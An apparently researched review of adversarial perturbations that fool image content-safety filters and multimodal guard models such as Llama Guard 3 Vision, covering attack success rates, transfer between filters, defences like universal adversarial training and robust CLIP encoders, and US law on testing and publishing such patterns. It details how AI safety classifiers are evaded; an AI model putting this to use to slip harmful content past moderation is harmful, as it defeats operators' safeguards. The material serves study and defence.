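Many chatbots that accept pictures now rely on a guard model, a separate network that checks the user's picture and text, and often the chatbot's reply. Meta tested its own open guard model in November 2024 (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024). The researchers used 100 harmful conversations that included a picture, and computed a perturbation for each one with full access to the model.

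Without perturbations, the guard model let through 21% of the harmful requests. With the smallest perturbations tested, it let through 70%. It must therefore have let through at least 62% of the requests it had previously flagged (49 of every 79).

The guard model did better when it was also given the chatbot's harmful reply. Altering the picture raised the share of conversations it passed from 6% to 22%, and to only 27% when the researchers put no limit on the alteration. Chi and colleagues think the model relies mostly on the text of the reply in this setting and little on the picture. If so, the lower figures are reassuring for anyone running the guard model, but they are weak evidence of how well it classifies images.

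Chi and colleagues measured only misses, and say in a footnote that making the model flag a safe conversation "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi, Zhou and colleagues disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), because someone could trigger false alarms to make a rival's service frustrating to use. They tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other open guard models on 100 safe pictures from each of two datasets, again with a separate perturbation for each picture.

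The perturbations caused false alarms in 76% to 86% of cases on the guard model used to compute them. Unaltered pictures caused false alarms in at most 0.4% of cases, partly because Shi and colleagues had replaced any request that a guard model flagged without a perturbation. In 77% to 81% of cases, they also got the guard model to put a harmless picture in a category they had chosen, such as violent crime.

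On the other three guard models, the same perturbations caused false alarms in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases. This is the clearest evidence against easy transfer between filters, and it's hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which perturbations from object classifiers disrupted a filter that the researchers couldn't inspect.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the different image encoders in the four guard models. They also weren't trying to make their perturbations transfer, and even count low transfer as an advantage for an attacker who runs a similar service and doesn't want the attack to disrupt it. In the experiments on object classifiers, changing only the method could turn a failed transfer into a successful one, so a different method might improve transfer here too.

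The kind of error may also matter, with misses transferring more easily than false alarms. To cause a miss, a perturbation may only have to make the picture harder to recognise, which many kinds of disruption could do. To cause a false alarm, it has to make the filter detect something that isn't in the picture, which may depend more on how each filter represents harmful content. The two studies can't settle this, because Lu and colleagues measured only misses, Shi and colleagues measured only false alarms, and they tested different systems.

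### Seven open filters

*UnsafeBench* compares the robustness of seven open filters. Five are conventional classifiers, four of which use CLIP as their backbone. The fifth, NudeNet, was trained on labelled pictures without a pretrained backbone. The other two use LLaVA and InstructBLIP, general vision-language models that give written answers to questions about pictures.

For each filter, the researchers drew three samples of 500 pictures that it had classified correctly. They measured how many it still classified correctly in four tests, one with random noise and three with attacks that computed a new perturbation for every picture. The table shows the average over the four tests and the result for the most effective attack.

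| Filter | Real photographs: average | Real photographs: most effective attack | AI-generated pictures: average | AI-generated pictures: most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four CLIP-based classifiers | 41–51% | 0–0.2% | 36–44% | 0–0.1% |
| NudeNet | 30% | 0% | 29% | 0.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 56% | 16% | 63% | 32% |
| LLaVA | 73% | 46% | 67% | 47% |

The averages overstate how robust the conventional filters are because they include accuracy under random noise, where nearly every filter classified almost all pictures correctly. A filter that failed completely under all three attacks would still average about 25%. NudeNet had the lowest average, so the researchers conclude that pretrained backbones make filters more robust. But the most effective attack defeated the CLIP-based filters as thoroughly as it defeated NudeNet.

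The two vision-language filters held up better than the conventional ones. This may be partly because the researchers had to adapt their attacks to filters that answer in sentences. The attack that defeated all five conventional filters left LLaVA correct on 71% of real photographs, and a different attack lowered that to 46%. An attack better suited to such filters might lower it further.

Most filters were also easier to fool on AI-generated pictures, by up to ten percentage points on average. The conventional filters tended to be less confident about these pictures, which suggests the pictures were closer to the decision boundary. InstructBLIP was the exception, with a higher average on AI-generated pictures.

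The same team then trained LLaVA further on labelled safe and unsafe pictures. Under the most effective of the three attacks, the new filter still correctly classified 93% of the benchmark's pictures and 88% of those from an outside collection. The improvement is surprisingly large, since the researchers don't mention training the filter on perturbed pictures. They tested their own filter with the attacks they already had, so the result needs an independent check with attacks designed for that filter.

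*UnsafeBench* doesn't separate misses from false alarms in its robustness results. This hardly matters for the conventional filters under the most effective attack, because they get almost every picture wrong and so must be blocking nearly all the safe ones and passing nearly all the unsafe ones. But it matters a great deal for LLaVA. If 60 of every 100 sampled pictures were safe, as in the full dataset, and LLaVA got 54 of the 100 wrong, all 54 errors could be false alarms, or LLaVA could have missed all 40 unsafe pictures and blocked 14 safe ones.

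The near-total failures also depended on computing a separate perturbation for each picture, since a fixed pattern that pushes most pictures towards one label can't cause both kinds of error at such high rates.

### One pattern for many pictures

Tests of fixed patterns on filters are rarer, and the two clearest examples come from neighbouring fields. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, Phung and Stamp (2021) studied image spam, unwanted email that hides its message in a picture so that text filters can't read it. They tested four filters, made by training two types of network on each of two spam collections. The table compares the filters' accuracy under a universal pattern with their range of accuracy under three attacks that computed a separate perturbation for each picture.

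| Filter | Universal pattern | Three per-image attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, first collection | 98.7% | 89.2–98.8% |
| Convolutional network, first collection | 49.9% | 36.2–61.5% |
| Fully connected network, second collection | 94.3% | 69.7–93.5% |
| Convolutional network, second collection | 8.4% | 14.5–82.8% |

Averaged over the four filters, accuracy was 63% under the universal pattern and 67% to 73% under the per-image attacks, so the universal pattern was no weaker on average. However, it nearly disabled one filter and did almost nothing to two others. The universal results come from 251 test examples, while one of the per-image attacks has only 28.

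Phung and Stamp describe adding the pattern to spam, which suggests that most of the errors were misses. But they don't report misses and false alarms separately, or give each filter's accuracy on the unaltered test pictures. Their perturbations were large, and they don't compare them with random noise.

It's also unclear whether all four filters faced the same pattern. If each had its own, the results show that a pattern can work across pictures, but they don't show whether it transfers between filters. The researchers computed their perturbations on larger versions of the same spam filters, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from object classifiers either.

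*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020) gives clearer evidence of transfer between filters. A deepfake detector decides whether a picture or video of a person is real or manipulated. The researchers looked for a single pattern that would push every frame of any video towards a chosen answer. Patterns made for some detectors also worked on others.

Their test covered four convolutional systems from three competition entries. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, point out that these systems differed in several ways at once, including architecture and how they located and prepared faces. Nobody could tell from the results which similarities allowed the perturbations to transfer.

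### What deepfake detectors have to share

Mamede and colleagues ran a much larger experiment to answer that question. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet classification or face recognition) and five training sets. Using two attacks, they computed perturbations for 2,000 fake pictures on each detector and tested them on all the others, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors per attack.

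Mamede and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the target had flagged the fake picture before the attack and passed it as real afterwards. On average, attack A succeeded on 7% of these pictures and attack B on 20%. The table shows how much the success rate rose when the surrogate and the target shared a property. To isolate each property, they compared groups of surrogate-target pairs that matched on the other relevant properties.

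| Shared property | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 22 points | 13 points |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9 points | 21 points |
| Same training pictures | 3 points | 19 points |
| Same broad family, convolutional or transformer | 4 points | 7 points |

Shared pretraining helped both attacks, as the results on shared backbones would suggest. It was the most important property for attack B, but for attack A, shared architecture mattered more than twice as much. How well perturbations transfer between two filters therefore depends on the attack as well as on what the filters have in common.

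The result is relevant to transfer from object classifiers because half of the detectors were pretrained on ImageNet and may have inherited weaknesses from it. However, Mamede and colleagues didn't use a plain ImageNet classifier as a surrogate, so they didn't directly test transfer from object recognition to deepfake detection.

A detector can also be vulnerable even if average transfer to it is low. Mamede and colleagues found that an average of 96% of fake pictures got past a target when an attacker could choose the best perturbation for each picture from all the other detectors and both attacks. The average was still 64% after they excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or had trained on all of its fake pictures. This test still allowed surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target, which had been the best predictor of transfer for attack B.

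These are upper bounds, because the attacker would have to know which of up to 118 perturbations works on each picture, and a single fixed pattern offers no such choice. But the gap between 20% and 64% suggests that perturbations from different surrogates work on different pictures, so someone with a collection of patterns might evade a filter more often than someone with only one.

The detectors' average score for telling real pictures from fake was 93% on the type of fake they had trained on, 75% on a mixture of fakes, and 63% on pictures from another dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Commercial detectors may be harder to fool. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also altered only fake pictures, so their results cover fakes that detectors missed, but not real pictures wrongly flagged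 as fake.

### The missing test

A brief literature search found no study that tested one fixed pattern or direction on both an object classifier and a content-safety classifier. Each study described here lacks at least one part of such a test.

| Study | One fixed pattern | From object classifier to filter | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | No | Yes | Misses |
| Chi and colleagues | No | No | Misses |
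| Shi and colleagues | No | No | False alarms |
| *UnsafeBench* | No | No | Both, pooled |
| Phung and Stamp | Yes | No | Not separated |
| *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* | Yes | No | Errors towards a chosen answer |
| Mamede and colleagues | No | No | Misses |

The missing experiment would choose a direction using only object classifiers, then measure its effect on filters without adjusting it to them. The researchers would test each filter on both safe and unsafe pictures. They would report what share of the unsafe pictures it previously flagged now pass, and what share of the safe pictures it previously accepted are now blocked. A single fooling rate would not separate these two effects, as in the example with 900 safe and 100 unsafe pictures. They would also need separate figures for adding the direction, subtracting it, and using a multiple of it chosen for each picture,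 preferably without using the filter's answers.

The choice of filters matters as much as the choice of pictures. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier universal attack, AdvCLIP, as "quasi-black box" because the attacker can use the original encoder but not the classifier fine-tuned from it. Four of the filters in *UnsafeBench* use CLIP, so if a direction computed on CLIP fooled them, the most likely explanation would be their shared backbone. To find out whether the weakness is more general, researchers would also have to test filters with unrelated backbones, preferably including some trained to resist perturbations.

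Comparing the pattern with random noise of the same size and with a scrambled copy of itself would help rule out simpler explanations. The scrambled copy would disturb the picture about as much as the original but without its structure. If it caused as many misses, the filter would be sensitive to disruption in general, and the direction itself would explain little about the misses.

The tests would also need larger samples than most of these studies used. If 30 of 100 previously flagged pictures pass, the sampling error is plus or minus about nine percentage points; for 300 of 1,000, it is about three. Even if none of 100 pictures passes, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which might mean a large number of harmful pictures on a busy service.

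## Experiments on defending against a known direction

An operator who learns that a fixed pattern defeats a classifier can try training the classifier to resist it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in 2016 on VGG-F, where a universal pattern had changed 93.7% of labels. They computed ten patterns for the network, then trained it for five more passes through its training images, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. A new pattern computed for the retrained network changed 76.2% of labels.

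A second round, with ten patterns computed on the retrained network, didn't help. A new pattern computed afterward changed 80.0% of labels, and further rounds never brought that rate below 76.2%. The extra training also slightly raised the network's error rate on unaltered pictures.

### Blocking a pattern and removing the weakness

The 76.2% fooling rate is for a pattern that wasn't used in the retraining. The paper doesn't report a rate for the ten old patterns on the retrained network, which may well have become resistant to them. If so, the retraining would stop an attacker who only had a copy of one of the ten, but not one who could compute another.

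Ten known patterns may cover only a small part of a network's weak directions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose those directions fill a 100-dimensional subspace, and a defence removes everything along ten known patterns at right angles to each other. A random vector in the subspace has on average a tenth of its squared length along those ten, so the defence leaves it with √0.9, or about 95%, of its length. Real defences don't work this neatly, but an attacker has plenty of alternatives if a network has many universal perturbations.

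Training also moves the decision boundaries, so the retrained network may have weaknesses that the original lacked. This could explain why the second round did no better than the first, although the four-point difference may just reflect which pattern the algorithm happened to find. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suspect that defences of this type overfit to particular patterns, because the patterns stay the same while the network changes.

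### Training against a pattern that keeps changing

The obvious remedy is to update the pattern as the network learns. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, write this as a contest between the network's weights w and a single pattern δ:

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) · Σ l(w, xᵢ + δ) ]

Here l is the network's loss on one picture, N is the number of training pictures and ε is the budget. The inner part is a search for the pattern that most raises the current network's loss, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep this loss low. Solving the inner part from scratch after every change to the weights would take far too long, so Shafahi and colleagues keep one pattern throughout training. For each small batch of pictures, they adjust the weights to lower the loss and then adjust the pattern to raise it.

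This takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. Another version updates the weights and the pattern in the same step, which adds almost no computation. The table shows the finished networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures and under a universal pattern newly computed for each network. The budget was 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, in both training and testing.

| Network and training | Unaltered pictures | New universal pattern |
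|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, strong per-image attack | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, cheaper universal | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet, ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet, universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet, cheaper universal | 48.4% | 28.3% |

These results are much better than those of 2016, and the test was just as demanding, since the attacker had full access to the finished network. AlexNet, an eight-layer network like VGG-F, kept 85% of its accuracy under a pattern it had not been trained on. The defense lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by seven percentage points, compared with less than two on CIFAR-10.

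Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a pattern updated a little at a time can keep up with a changing network. The most effective version may avoid this problem, because each update can shift a pixel's perturbation by the whole budget. Two updates are enough to reverse the pattern completely, so in practice the network is trained against a wide variety of patterns.

Neither team tested its networks against a universal direction, which Choi and Farnia proposed only later. Resistance to fixed patterns doesn't guarantee resistance to directions, because a direction can do more damage than a fixed pattern. Shafahi and colleagues found that their networks had also become more robust to per-image attacks. This is some reason for optimism, because resistance to the worst per-image perturbations does guarantee resistance to directions.

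### Sharing each perturbation among a few pictures

Mummadi and colleagues propose shared adversarial training, which falls between training on a separate perturbation for each image and training on one perturbation for all of them. The method splits each batch into small groups and computes one perturbation per group. With groups of one, this is ordinary per-image training. As the groups grow, each perturbation has to work on more images at once and becomes more like a universal perturbation.

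A perturbation chosen for a group of images can do at least as much damage as one chosen for all images, because the attacker could use the universal perturbation for every group. By the same argument, per-image perturbations can do at least as much damage as group perturbations. Lowering the worst-case loss for groups therefore also limits the loss from universal perturbations, without preparing the network for the harsher per-image case.

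The researchers measured robustness as the smallest change per pixel value at which they could find a universal pattern that made a network misclassify 75% of pictures. They had full access to the trained networks. A better attack might succeed with a smaller change, so the measured values are upper limits on the networks' true robustness.

| Dataset | Before: accuracy and pattern size | After, no loss of accuracy | After, with some loss |
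|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3%, 14.9 steps | 22.7 steps | 44.1 steps at 90% accuracy |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | 77.6%, 8.4 steps | 15.0 steps | 25.6 steps at 72.7% accuracy |

Per-image training did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10, trailing the shared method by about 5 steps at the same accuracy. Both clearly beat the 2016 method of training on a fixed pool, which also took about 16 times as long per pass through the data.

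Mummadi and colleagues emphasise that the successful patterns become clearly visible. This helps the defender when the attacker needs to stay unnoticed, as with a sticker on a car's camera. But someone trying to get a picture past a content filter may not mind visible noise if people can still make out the picture.

Making a network more robust to universal patterns can also make it less robust to per-image attacks. Mummadi and colleagues trained a network to segment street scenes, then tried to make it output a completely different scene they had chosen in advance. The two hardened networks in the table both scored about 45 on unaltered pictures, compared with 49 for the undefended one. The other figures are the perturbation sizes the attacks needed, in steps.

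| Training | Fixed pattern, chosen scene | Fixed pattern, no chosen scene | Per-image attack, chosen scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Per-image adversarial | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

The researchers suggest that a per-image perturbation can erase features of the picture, such as the edge of a window, as well as add new ones. A universal pattern is the same for every picture, so it can't be matched to the positions of features to erase them and has to add structure instead. They suggest that shared training mostly teaches the network to ignore added structure.

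An operator therefore has to decide whether universal or per-image attacks matter more. Per-image attacks have caused near-total failures in content-safety classifiers, so anyone who can compute a perturbation for each image could still easily evade a filter hardened mainly against universal patterns.

### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

Retraining a classifier isn't always possible, but some defences leave it unchanged. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) describes one that places a second network, the rectifier, in front of the classifier. The rectifier takes in a picture and returns a corrected version. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed, and the rectifier learns to correct pictures so that the classifier gives each one the same label as the clean original.

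A separate detector examines the difference between the picture and its corrected version. If it finds signs of a universal pattern, the classifier gets the corrected version. Otherwise it gets the original. The defense therefore reduces accuracy on clean pictures only when the detector raises a false alarm. Akhtar and colleagues report success rates of up to 97.5% on new pictures with patterns that weren't used to train the rectifier, in tests on GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-F.

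Training the rectifier takes many example patterns, but the 2016 procedure was too slow to compute more than about a hundred. So Akhtar and colleagues made extra ones by taking small random steps along the patterns they already had. Each synthetic pattern is a combination of real ones, so it adds variety only within the subspace that the real ones span. A pattern from outside that subspace may be quite unlike the rectifier's training examples.

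Mopuri and colleagues found that the rectifier did poorly against patterns from their method, which it hadn't been trained on, and that simple transformations of the input were a better defense. "Unseen" patterns can thus be new examples of a familiar type or come from a different method, and the second is a much harder test.

The success rates also depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rectifier can treat it and the classifier as one network and compute stronger perturbations against both. They expect the detector to catch these more easily, but Mummadi and colleagues consider it unclear whether the defence would withstand an informed attacker. Shafahi and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers who knew about similar filtering defences easily got round them, at least with per-image perturbations.

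Simple input transformations, such as smoothing or JPEG compression, discard fine detail, which may include the perturbation. They need no training and no access to the classifier. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that compression sometimes restores the correct label but isn't a sufficient defence by itself.

An attacker can also make the pattern withstand transformations by applying them while computing it, as Xu and colleagues did. Shift tests by Park and colleagues suggest that universal patterns withstand transformations better than per-image perturbations even without this step.

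### A robust encoder for explicit images

Many content-safety classifiers use CLIP as their backbone, so a more robust CLIP encoder could protect many of them at once. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested such encoders on the detection of explicit images. Their most successful method for this task starts from an ordinary CLIP encoder φ₀ and trains a new encoder φ to minimise

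max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

for pictures x from ImageNet. The new encoder learns to place an altered picture close to where the old one placed the clean original. This requires no labels and no explicit pictures. Since the representations stay close to the old ones, developers can use the new encoder as a direct replacement.

The detector compared each picture with 1,500 labelled reference pictures (500 safe, 500 explicit and 500 in an intermediate class for uncertain cases) and copied the label of the most similar one. Croce and colleagues then computed a separate perturbation for every test picture, with twice the budget used to train the robust encoder. The attacker knew the encoder but not the reference pictures.

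| Encoder | Explicit pictures flagged: unaltered | Explicit pictures flagged: attacked | Safe pictures accepted: unaltered | Safe pictures accepted: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

With the ordinary encoder, the attack made the detector miss at least 95% of the explicit pictures it had previously flagged, compared with at least 19% with the robust one. The detector's performance on unaltered pictures hardly changed, but the robust encoders lost accuracy on ordinary classification tasks.

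The method used to make the encoder robust affects how many unaltered explicit pictures it flags. A version trained on ImageNet labels, with no requirement to stay close to the original representations, flagged only 79% of them. Two older types of robust model flagged between 62% and 66%.

Under attack, the detector with the robust encoder labeled 34% of safe pictures explicit and put another 15% in the intermediate class. This is much better than the 89% that ordinary CLIP labeled explicit, but this many false alarms would still be a serious nuisance on a busy service.

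The same trade-off appeared when Croce and colleagues added their detector to an existing filter. The developers of LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned pictures, had used a CLIP-based filter to remove explicit material. In a two-class test, this filter flagged 99.6% of unaltered explicit pictures and 28% of attacked ones. An attacker who also knew the small classifier on top of the encoder could reduce the detection rate for attacked pictures to zero.

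Blocking any picture that either detector flagged raised the share of attacked explicit pictures caught to 91%. But the combination accepted 9% of attacked safe pictures, fewer than either detector alone, because a false alarm from one was enough to block a picture. The researchers accept these false alarms because their main aim is to keep explicit pictures out of a dataset, but a service with many legitimate users might not.

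Croce and colleagues didn't test a universal pattern, but their figures suggest a limit on how well one could work. A per-image attacker could have chosen any fixed pattern within the same budget, including any permitted multiple of a direction. If their attack came close to the worst case for each picture, a universal pattern or direction would leave roughly three-quarters or more of the explicit pictures flagged. A stronger attack, or one that used the reference pictures, could lower that figure.

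### Who can install each defence

A service operator who has the classifier's weights and training data has the widest choice of defenses. Universal adversarial training takes about twice as long as ordinary training, which may be practical for a small filter but not for a large backbone. Mummadi and colleagues hardened already-trained networks with further training, so an operator might not have to train a new one from scratch.

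An operator who can't change the classifier could put a rectifier in front of it, though this adds computation for every picture. Training a rectifier requires the classifier's gradients, which customers of a closed commercial service don't have. Akhtar and colleagues found that a rectifier trained for one network protected another about as well, so these customers might be able to use one built for a public model. Otherwise, they can only transform pictures before sending them.

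None of the training defences needs a published pattern. In every experiment, the researchers computed perturbations on the network they were defending, because those expose its current weaknesses. A pattern made for another network is more useful as a test. An operator can add it to a sample of safe and unsafe pictures and count the new errors, which takes no expertise in computing perturbations. Passing that test is weak evidence that a network will resist the next pattern, since training on ten patterns did little to protect VGG-F against new ones.

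Users of a public backbone depend on someone else to produce a robust version, which they then have to install themselves. For a detector like the one Croce and colleagues built, installing it means reprocessing 1,500 reference pictures. A developer who trained a classifier on top of the old encoder would have to check that it still works, and one who retrained the whole encoder would have to repeat that training. Filters with only their final layers retrained need the new encoder most and are among the easiest to move to it.

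But the organisation that maintains a backbone can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. Some filters will no longer have a maintainer, and a pattern that works on the old encoder will keep working on them, however good the replacement is.

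## The law on computing, testing and publishing a universal direction

The legal risk doesn't necessarily end with the experiment, because a published pattern can outlast any fix. The law distinguishes between computing a direction on one's own copy of a network, trying it on a live service, publishing the paper or the file, and using a file that somebody else published. No court in the United States or Europe appears to have ruled on any of these acts in a case about an adversarial image, so lawyers have to reason from statutes written for computer break-ins and from cases about things like poker machines and DVD software.

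### Computing a direction on one's own copy

The main US law against computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, in the US Code's *Title 18 § 1030* (2015). Its most relevant provisions here are sections 1030(a)(2) and 1030(a)(5)(A). The first makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The second makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a "protected computer" without authorisation.

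Almost every computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, including the researcher's own. But owners can authorise themselves to use their computers, so computing a direction on a downloaded network clearly breaches neither provision.

The network's licence may still restrict what a researcher does with it. OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Meta's vision guard model is built on Llama 3.2, whose acceptable-use policy forbids users to intentionally circumvent safety measures. It is unclear whether a private experiment would break such a rule. If it did, the likely result would be a claim for breach of contract or copyright, not a prosecution.

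Someone without a copy of the target model might build a surrogate by querying a commercial service and training on its answers. The law on live services then applies from the first query. In Europe, making a pattern can also be an offence under laws against making hacking tools, even before anyone has used or shared it, depending on what its maker intends.

### Trying it on a live service

Lu et al. and Xu et al. tested commercial services without breaking into any computer. They sent the services an ordinary kind of input and got wrong answers.

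In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) consider whether this counts as hacking. In one hypothetical case, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a rival's plant so that the rival's cars misread them. A prosecutor could argue that he transmitted "information" to the cars and endangered the public. If he had caused a crash by breaking into the cars' software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. The defence could answer that he bypassed no security measure, and that changing something a camera may happen to see is very different from sending a computer a command.

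Calo and colleagues thought the two sides might be equally strong. They also worried about where a court could draw the line. Makeup that defeats face recognition relies on similar technical principles whether the wearer is a shoplifter or someone who doesn't want to be watched.

The closest real case they found is *United States v. Kane*. A gambler discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold him liable under the CFAA, because he hadn't circumvented any security. An adversarial picture is similar, since the user supplies an input that the system is built to accept and exploits a flaw in its response. But the decision is unpublished and has little value as precedent.

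*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) argues that the CFAA has kept up surprisingly well with thirty years of new technology, but that adversarial attacks might be an exception. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, a 2020 workshop paper by Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, gave firmer answers. At the time, US appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Some held that using permitted access for an improper purpose was enough, which could include breaking a website's terms of service. Others required the user to get past a technical barrier. The table shows the paper's conclusions for four kinds of attack.

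| Attack | Exceeds access, narrow reading | Exceeds access, broad reading | Causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Stealing a model through queries | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming a model to do another task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |

Sending an adversarial picture to a filter is an evasion attack, which breaches neither provision in their analysis because it doesn't bypass a technical barrier or delete or corrupt data. Building a surrogate from a service's outputs is riskier under the broad reading, because a court might call it reverse engineering, which the service's terms forbid.

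Their answer on evasion is less certain than the three "No" entries suggest. They assumed five rules modelled on Google's terms for outside developers, none of which mentions misleading inputs or safety filters. If the terms had banned bypassing a service's filters, the broad reading could have supported a different answer.

They also treat evasion and reprogramming differently without explaining why. Both attacks use a specially made input and leave the stored network unchanged. If making a network count squares impairs its "integrity", it isn't obvious why making a filter classify an explicit picture as "safe" doesn't.

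The argument for damage is probably stronger for false alarms than for misses. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), an appeals court found that a flood of calls and emails caused damage because it diminished a company's ability to use its systems. Making a filter block thousands of harmless pictures is closer to that case than getting one explicit picture through.

### What Van Buren changed

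The US Supreme Court rejected the government's broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Court ruled six to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because a person does that only by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It objected that the government's reading would criminalise embellishing a dating profile against a website's rules.

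Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted this outcome, which removes much of the risk they had identified for people who query a service. It is now settled that an improper motive doesn't turn permitted access into an offence under section 1030(a)(2). But in a footnote, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the limits on access have to be technical or can also come from contracts and policies. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that the Court did not adopt the purely technical test that some scholars had urged.

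The majority also described "damage" and "loss" in the CFAA as technological harms, such as corrupted files. This supports the view that fooling a classifier does no damage. But Van Buren wasn't charged with causing damage, so a later court could read section 1030(a)(5)(A) more broadly.

The case doesn't settle whether a user who fools a chatbot's guard model obtains information without being entitled to it. Getting past an upload filter gives the user no information that the service was holding back, because the filter decides whether the service will publish the user's own picture. A guard model, however, can prevent the user from receiving an answer. A prosecutor could call it a technical gate and argue that the user wasn't entitled to the answer. The defence could reply that an answer the chatbot has yet to write isn't stored in a forbidden part of the computer, but both arguments are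 untested.

The legal position is different if the classifier controls a login. Someone who uses a pattern to pass as another person at a face-recognition lock, then reads that person's files, has entered a closed part of the system. Doing this is much closer to using a stolen password than to fooling a content filter.

### Terms of service

A user who breaks a service's terms may still face a claim for breach of contract. Kendra Albert, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, compared adversarial attacks to playing Go Fish rather than hacking. According to SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, which covered a talk by Albert and the paper's other authors, operators may do better with contract law than with hacking law, because a well-drafted agreement can cover any kind of attack. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden users to bypass its services'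 safety measures.

A claim for breach of contract can succeed even where a CFAA claim would probably fail. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, an appeals court held in 2022 that collecting the data probably didn't breach the CFAA. Later that year, a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and an operator has to show a loss to recover much money. Operators more often close the account, which can end a research project without a lawsuit. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that strict terms mostly deter honest researchers, since determined attackers ignore them.

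Testing a content filter can also break the law if the test set includes images of child sexual abuse. Possessing these images is a crime in the United States and across Europe, and outside researchers generally can't claim an exemption.

### Publishing the paper or the file in the United States

The CFAA has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. The nearest provision, section 1030(a)(6), makes it a crime to traffic, with intent to defraud, in "any password or similar information" that allows unauthorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren*, the Court linked this provision to authentication, the step at which a computer checks a user's credentials. A pattern that defeats a face-recognition lock might count as "similar information", but one that gets a picture past a content filter almost certainly doesn't, because it gives nobody access to the computer.

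If Congress or a state banned such files, the courts would have to decide how far the First Amendment protects them. A paper that explains a method and reports results is ordinary speech with strong protection. Courts have been more divided about software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

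A third appeals court was more sceptical in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2025), a case about computer files for printing guns. It held that First Amendment protection for code isn't automatic and depends on what the particular code expresses and how people use it.

None of these cases concerned a list of pixel values. A pattern is less like speech than source code is, because a programmer learns almost nothing from reading the pattern's numbers. But it is also a picture, and Park and colleagues learned something about universal perturbations from the bird heads in theirs. A court that followed *Corley* would probably give the pattern some protection but allow a narrow law aimed at its effect on filters. The paper would keep its full protection, so the paper and the pattern could have different legal status even if the researchers released them together.

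Section 1201 of Title 17, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, makes it an offence to supply technology designed primarily to get round a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work or protects the owner's rights in it. A filter for explicit pictures isn't such a measure, because the user already has the picture and the filter isn't there to protect anyone's copyright.

A filter that recognises copyrighted pictures and blocks their upload is a better fit, since it limits copying and display. No court seems to have applied the ban to a perturbation that defeats such a filter. The scholars speaking in SC Media's report thought the ban could conceivably cover attacks that manipulate an algorithm, but this is not established law.

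The statute has narrow exceptions for encryption research and security testing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions, but these protect only the person who bypasses the measure, not someone who supplies a tool to bypass it. In 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for research on generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the providers' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

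### European offences of supplying hacking tools

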